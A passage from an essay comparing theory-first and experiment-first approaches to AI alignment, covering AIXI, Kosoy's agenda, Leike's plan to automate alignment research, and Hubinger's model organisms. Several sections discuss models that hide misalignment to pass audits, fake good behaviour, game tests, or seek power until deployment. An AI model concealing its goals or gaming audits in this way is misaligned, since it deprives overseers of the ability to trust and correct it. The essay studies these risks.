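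One reader replied that scientists look for room-temperature superconductors without having one to study. The reader argued that alignment researchers can study people and cheaply test language models, and that a theory of agency that explains neither is unlikely to explain the first powerful AI. The reader also suspected that computation is unusual among intuitive ideas in having a tidy definition.

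A related exchange concerns two imaginary groups of early astronomers. One insists that planets move in circles, and the other says that nature is too messy for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the right answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, accepts this for planets but points out that sociologists who took the same approach to happiness might spend years on elegant, useless equations. Nobody knows yet whether agency has a simple mathematical description, as planetary motion does.

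Altair's third premise has weakened since the essay appeared in August 2025. The hundreds of agents that worked together to attack Hugging Face in July 2026 showed at least some of the behaviour that theorists worry about.

### Extrapolating from tests

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher whom MIRI has supported, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that data alone can't show how a result extends to new domains, larger systems or different algorithms. In her view, aligning a superintelligence requires a theory because it depends on such extensions.

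Suppose three generations of a model misbehave in 8, 4 and 2 per cent of tests. If the rate halves each time, the next three figures will be 1, 0.5 and 0.25 per cent. But a quadratic curve fits the same three points and continues with 2, 4 and 8 per cent. The measurements alone can't show which forecast is right, but a theory of what causes the misbehaviour might.

Kosoy also explains why people can't avoid extrapolating. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she told Petillo that a program which does nothing is perfectly safe but can't protect anyone from a dangerous AI. A system that could would have to plan far better than people, which takes it well outside the human data that language models learn from. She adds Soares's point that enough trial and error will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, but that nothing similar pulls them towards human values.

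Leike proposes extrapolating in small steps, by aligning the next generation of models and then using it to help align the one after. This makes each extrapolation safer, but it relies on people noticing when a step has failed.

### Selecting for concealment

Soares and Fallenstein worried that a system smarter than its testers might behave well in every test. Repeated testing could make this worse, because developers keep models that pass and retrain those that fail. If some misaligned models can recognise a test and behave well during it, a growing share of the models that pass will be hiding their faults.

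Suppose a laboratory trains 1,000 candidate models. Of these, 100 are aligned and always pass its audit, 100 conceal their misalignment and pass 90 per cent of the time, and 800 are openly misaligned and pass 5 per cent of the time. Then 230 models pass, of which 43 per cent are aligned and 39 per cent are concealing their misalignment. If the laboratory improves the audit until it catches every openly misaligned model, 190 pass. The aligned share rises to 53 per cent, but the share concealing their misalignment also rises, to 47 per cent.

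The argument depends on how common concealment is among the candidate models. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were concealers, concealers would make up about 8 per cent of the models that passed the improved audit. Anthropic's experiment with removing test awareness from Claude Opus 4.5 is some evidence that concealment was rare in that model. Theory can't establish how common concealment is, so the argument supports better experiments at least as much as it supports theory.

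### Aiming at an undefined target

Kosoy poses a dilemma about any aspect of intelligent agency that people don't understand. If an AI lacks that aspect, it is probably too weak to protect humanity. If the AI has it, the AI is probably misaligned, because its designers don't know how that aspect works and alignment is a small target. She concludes that every fundamental question about agency matters for alignment, even when nobody can point to a specific use for the answer.

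*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, had taken the opposite view. Physicists haven't unified gravity with the other forces, but they know enough to send people to the Moon. Similarly, Leike and colleagues aimed only for enough alignment to be useful in practice, and for confidence that each new system was more aligned than current ones. They also thought that a system could learn people's intentions without a definition, since most people do.

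This reply shows that a complete theory isn't always necessary, and Kosoy's dilemma seems too strong as stated. People use many things safely without fully understanding them. But the comparison with physics only partly helps Leike. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had a theory of gravity that was more than accurate enough, and they knew where it would break down, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of trained networks.

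### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's own programme starts from AIXI and tries to repair it. She wants a theory in which researchers can prove that a design is aligned, given stated assumptions, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. Such a proof wouldn't remove all risk, just as a secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. But people would only have to check the assumptions, instead of trusting a long chain of informal arguments. Even without a proof, she expects the theory to supply useful concepts, as "heat" and "work" help engineers think about engines.

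She lists five problems with AIXI:

- **Computation.** Efficient alternatives to AIXI exist, but only for sets of hypotheses that are too limited to describe the real world and usually rule out irreversible mistakes.
- **Guarantees.** Kosoy wants guarantees about how quickly an agent learns to act well in whatever world it is in, not just on average.
- **Values.** AIXI values only what it observes, while people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria.
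- **Privilege.** AIXI measures simplicity by how easily a program produces its own percepts. Physicists look for simple laws about particles and fields. They don't look for laws about the colours on somebody's retina, which would be horrifically complicated.
- **Description.** The theory defines an ideal agent but doesn't tell people how to recognise a real one or work out what it wants. Any behaviour is optimal for a goal of behaving in exactly that way.

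A password game shows why the guarantees are difficult even when no mistake is permanent. An agent enters 20 bits one at a time and gets a reward only if all of them are correct. Otherwise it starts again. This world is simple, since describing it takes only about 20 bits beyond the fixed rules, and an agent that knew the password could reach the reward in 20 steps. But an agent that doesn't know it needs about half a million attempts on average, or 10 million steps, and each extra bit roughly doubles the learning time. So a world's simplicity and ease of navigation are not enough to guarantee fast learning.

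One of Kosoy's main tools is infra-Bayesianism, which allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. For example, it might specify every second bit of a sequence and leave the others open. The agent then plans for the worst case in whatever is left open. This lets a small agent learn something true about a world too complex for it to model completely. Kosoy has also used the theory to design Physicalist Superimitation, a hypothetical method for an AI to learn a user's values and act on them.

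In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure that it would do so in time, since most of the work lay ahead. In the interview with Petillo, she guessed that AI capable of threatening humanity's survival was several decades away. Wyeth and many others now expect it much sooner. If they are right, the agenda is more likely to help by revealing problems than by supplying a finished design. Even so, Kosoy thinks theory should be the priority. She argues that if governments delay dangerous AI, people will still need something to do with the extra time.

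### The streetlight

Most of the field works on experiments, but that may not be evidence that experiments are the better choice. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth compares the field to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice spends months trying to get models to reveal what they know, realises she has made no progress, and leaves for a job in governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other. He produces small but visible results, so he carries on and funders keep supporting him. Over time, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter. Companies add to the effect, since a chief executive who wants to build general AI quickly will prefer advisers whose views allow it.

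Wentworth admits that this process would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones, so the argument shows only that popularity is weak evidence. Wentworth assumes that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons. A later reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that the essay misdescribes the technical backgrounds of many new researchers.

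The same process could affect theorists. A theorem about an agent with unlimited computation is also a visible result, and it may be easier to prove than anything useful about a neural network.

Another reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* also blamed MIRI's history. When MIRI gave up on its programme, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed, although one organisation's failure is fairly weak evidence about approaches as different as Kosoy's.

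### Fields without data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a historical case for experiment. The number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length, and every step may contain a mistake. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of 20 independent steps has only a 36 per cent chance of being right throughout. People usually find mistakes by checking their arguments against new data, so a field that can't get data will tend to split into schools that argue for decades without settling anything.

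Millidge points out that unaided reasoning has been slow even when it was easy. Evolution follows from a few facts that farmers have always known, such as that offspring resemble their parents and that some animals have more offspring than others, but nobody worked it out properly until the nineteenth century. Practice also tends to come before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't begin to explain the limits of such engines until more than a century later.

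Theorists can point to Turing's work on computation and Einstein's on relativity, which owed much more to thought than to new experiments. They can also point out that most experiments produce nothing useful. The reader who criticised Altair replied that such theories succeeded because scientists later tested them and discarded the ones that failed. That seems right, but it supports testing theories more than starting from experiments.

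*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues more narrowly that almost all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error rather than sophisticated theory, so progress in aligning these systems will probably come the same way. The weakness of this comparison is that people can usually tell when they have made a model more capable, whereas a model that has only learned to look aligned may get the same score as one that is aligned.

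Millidge thinks theory is needed to carry results over to stronger systems, but that waiting fifty years for a theory of superintelligence would probably be fatal. Millidge proposes deliberately producing deception and similar faults in weak models, studying them safely, and building a theory from the results. Millidge would share Yudkowsky's pessimism if studying weak models revealed nothing about strong ones and nobody could contain a strong one long enough to study it.

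### What idealised agents have predicted

A related complaint is that theories of idealised agents have rarely helped people predict or fix anything in a real system, as a theory should. In 2017, Dewey found no case in which one had.

Wyeth replies that the AIXI picture has turned out fairly accurate. Pretrained networks are close to black-box predictors, as in AIXI, and developers then train them with rewards. But the resemblance is loose, Wyeth noticed it afterwards, and many people built such systems without having heard of AIXI. The argument about reward tampering is a better example, because its defenders published it years before agents began to study their scorers, though they didn't specify which systems would do this or when. The most precise successful predictions so far came from an equation, unrelated to AIXI, that Beam's developers fitted to their training runs.

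### Aligning the methods already in use

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a middle way between starting from theory and starting from experiment. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that people would build "prosaic" general AI, using known methods and no new ideas about how intelligence works. He imagined an automated company that learned to maximise its profit by selling cheaper products, but also by influencing governments and extorting its rivals. He argued that nobody would know how to align such a system and that building it wouldn't teach them how, so people should start working on aligning systems built with methods already in use.

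Christiano also answered the objection that this effort might be wasted if the details change. Researchers can work on the most likely design. If its probability is $p$, knowing the design in advance would make their work at most $1/p$ times as efficient. With $p=0.2$, that is a factor of five, which is a serious loss of efficiency but not a reason to wait.

Some people at MIRI thought it was probably impossible to align AI of this kind without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to prove something impossible, because you have to rule out every solution anyone might think of. If the MIRI claim were true, it would be extremely important to know, since people would then have to agree not to build such systems.

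Christiano's estimate now looks too low, since the strongest AI systems are neural networks trained by broadly the methods he had in mind. That supports his choice of subject, but it doesn't show that the problem is solvable. Researchers can also work on current methods without running experiments, as Christiano did when he later spent much of his time on mathematical approaches to the same systems.

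### Handing over the research

Leike's plan to hand alignment research over to AI leaves less for people to solve themselves. In *Alignment MVP*, he argues that a complete solution may be beyond human researchers. An AI that helped them find one wouldn't need to be fully aligned or have internet access. It wouldn't need to be smarter than the best experts either, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once.

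The plan relies on the premise that judging an idea is easier than having one. Leike asks how good the best of a million ideas from a future model might be. The answer depends on how well the judges can tell sound ideas from unsound ones. Suppose 1,000 of the million ideas are sound, and the judges accept all of these and 1 per cent of the rest. They accept about 11,000 ideas, of which only one in eleven is sound. Generating more ideas doesn't change that proportion. If the judges accept only one unsound idea in 100,000, about 99 per cent of the accepted ideas are sound.

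Leike has a good reply to doubts about whether people can judge alignment proposals from AI systems. If people can't recognise a good proposal, they can't safely adopt one from a human theorist either. But a proof may be easier to check than an experimental programme, which is one advantage of Kosoy's approach. Leike concedes that a system able to help with alignment might speed up other AI research more than alignment research.

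A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* agreed that early AI helpers are extremely important, but thought delegation could fail in many ways. The commenter considered it about equally important for people to do alignment research themselves, partly because doing a lot of it is a good way to learn how to automate it.

### A worried view from within empirical work

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger argues that this is weak evidence about later models, because researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem.

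Like Leike, Hubinger points out that people can still judge what models do. Models have learned bad goals and faked good behaviour, but so far clumsily, often stating their intentions in their written reasoning. More capable models may imitate a much subtler kind of AI than the blackmailing ones in fiction.

At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger estimated the chance of catastrophe from three sources. Training on text alone might produce a misaligned agent (5 to 10 per cent). Reinforcement learning might bring out a misaligned character the model had learned to imitate (10 to 15 per cent). Training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, might produce an agent that sought power and hid its goals until deployment (20 to 25 per cent). Hubinger has since lowered the first estimate to between 1 and 5 per cent, because models trained to predict text have remained predictors. The third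 source still worries Hubinger most, because developers had barely begun that kind of training.

Hubinger supports using AI for alignment research but doesn't think people can leave the hard parts to it. He thinks the work will probably still need a lot of human help when it reaches the hard parts, and that aligning the AI researcher may itself involve some of them. People also need to know what they are asking the AI to do, and there may be too little time if they leave the hard parts until the end.

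Hubinger's alternative is a different kind of experiment. Researchers would build "model organisms", models with a deliberate fault, to test whether a method finds and removes it. They would also look for signs of misalignment inside the network, since a model that is better at hiding misalignment in its behaviour isn't necessarily better at hiding it in its internal computation. This is close to what Millidge proposed, and it is the best empirical answer to the worry about concealment. It still assumes that faults people create resemble those that arise on their own.

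### What AIXI assumes about access

Wyeth places AIXI between the two traditions. He compares approaches to safety by how much access they assume people will have to a system's internals. Assistance games assume too much, because they take for granted that the system can identify the human. Singular learning theory, which studies the fine structure of networks as they train, may be too detailed, because even someone who understood all of that structure might not know which result to aim for.

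People could see the probabilities from AIXI's predictor, but seeing the hypotheses behind them wouldn't help much, because these are arbitrary programs and no general method can determine what such programs will do. Wyeth expects about this level of access to real AI. Pretrained language models also provide probabilities without a readable explanation. Safety researchers can therefore plan around features that engineers might be able to supply, such as a usable predictor, a short horizon or caution in unfamiliar situations, but they shouldn't count on finding an object labelled "human values" inside a network.

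Wyeth concedes that reinforcement learning weakens the comparison, because it produces a policy with no separate planner to inspect. A reader raised the more serious objection that AIXI can't represent the problem of inner alignment, which is getting a trained system to adopt the intended goal, because AIXI pursues whatever goal its designers write down.

Wyeth replies first that an AIXI with a bad prior could hold a strange and lasting belief about what produces its reward, and that its behaviour might then look much like that of a system with the wrong goal. Cohen adds that inner misalignment was first described in the AIXI framework. Second, Wyeth expects future systems to train on a huge range of tasks and then receive rewards throughout long jobs. He asks why something like a change of date would suddenly make such a system pursue a different goal without also ruining its abilities.

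Soares's point about values suggests an answer. Training and experience tend to correct the loss of an ability, because the system then fails at its task, whatever the task is, but a system that acquires a different goal can keep succeeding by its own standards. Wyeth's first reply shows that AIXI can imitate some symptoms of inner misalignment, but researchers need trained systems to study how training instils a goal. Wyeth isn't confident about this, and says the AIXI picture leads him to think less about giving an AI the right values and more about keeping it under control.

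### Theory about learning

Some theorists want to explain trained networks rather than ideal agents. AIXI Labs has a position paper on this, which it summarises in its announcement. Academics have largely abandoned algorithmic information theory, the study of information in terms of program length, and this may be why their theories of learning offer so little to people who work with modern networks.

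*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar case. If every possible continuation of some data were equally likely, no method of prediction would do better than any other. A common explanation for neural networks' success is that real data are simple and networks favour simple patterns. The paper points out that this leaves open what "simple" is relative to, and that past success can't by itself justify trusting simplicity in future, because that inference already assumes the future will resemble the past. In response, it proves that no realistic alternative can predict much better than a suitable universal predictor, although nobody can be sure that this predictor will be accurate.

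That guarantee is modest and covers only prediction. AIXI Labs accepts that even with a perfect account of how networks generalise, people would still have to choose the right generalisation and train for it.

The UK's Alignment Project funds a broader range of theory. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* says that without a theory of training, the alternative is to use trial and error and hope for the result people want. The programme's research questions include whether researchers can forecast during training that a model is about to become deceptive, which choices of data and algorithm make deception more likely, and how quickly a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further. These questions resemble Hubinger's, but the programme also aims for mathematical answers that apply before anyone has observed the failure.

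Part of the programme draws directly on Kosoy. Its goal is a computable replacement for Solomonoff induction that still favours simple hypotheses and allows efficient planning, so that proofs can apply to systems developers could run. Another part concerns methods such as debate. A proof might show that a method produces honest answers in 99.9 per cent of cases, but a system that made 10,000 important decisions could still be dishonest in 10 of them. The programme therefore also covers how to limit the harm from those cases.

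Edmund Lau of AISI helped lead this call for research. In November 2025, the University of Sydney hosted a question session with Lau in a series that also included lectures by Wyeth and Hutter, so people working on ideal agents and people working on real training talk to each other. The programme's main task for theorists is to explain a kind of system that already exists, which is different from the task Hutter took on in 2000.

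### Observations that would change minds

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and researchers could collect evidence on most of them before anyone builds a superintelligence.

| Question | Evidence for starting from theory | Evidence for starting from experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Do results on one generation of models predict the next? | Forecasts that researchers publish in advance keep failing as models improve | The forecasts hold for several generations, including models that work with little supervision |
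| How common is concealed misalignment? | Researchers find hidden goals inside models that had passed good audits | Teams that reliably find hidden goals planted by others find none in ordinary models |
| Can people judge research they couldn't have done? | Experts accept AI-written proposals that contain planted errors | Experts find nearly all the errors, even in unfamiliar work |
| Do ideal agents tell us about trained ones? | A surprising prediction from an AIXI variant comes true in several kinds of model | Such predictions do no better than guesses based on the training data |
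| Does agency have a tidy theory? | One definition helps to predict both people and AI systems | New definitions keep appearing, and none predicts anything |

The evidence in the left-hand column would not always help existing theories. If forecasts failed with every new generation, people would have more reason to want a theory, but Kosoy's would be no closer to completion. Failed predictions from AIXI would count against AIXI but not against the UK programme. Similarly, experimenters could have an excellent record of forecasting up to human level and still not know whether it would continue beyond that.

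The question about judges may be the easiest to test now. Researchers could insert subtle errors into some alignment proposals and ask experts who hadn't seen the proposals to separate the flawed ones from the sound ones, with and without help from AI. Leike's plan would look much better if the experts succeeded on problems they couldn't have solved themselves. If they failed, both AI-written research and informal human theory would be less trustworthy, and proofs that a computer can check would be more valuable.

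When superintelligence will arrive is also a factual question, but agreeing on the answer wouldn't settle the dispute, since MIRI's leaders and Wyeth drew different conclusions from a short deadline. Leike's plan uses faster AI progress to speed up alignment research too.

Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Kosoy wants a proof whose assumptions people can check, while Leike and colleagues were willing to accept confidence that each system was better aligned than the last. Two people could agree that a model had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to use it for research. Their answers would depend partly on what they expected to happen if they waited and whether they thought other developers would wait too.
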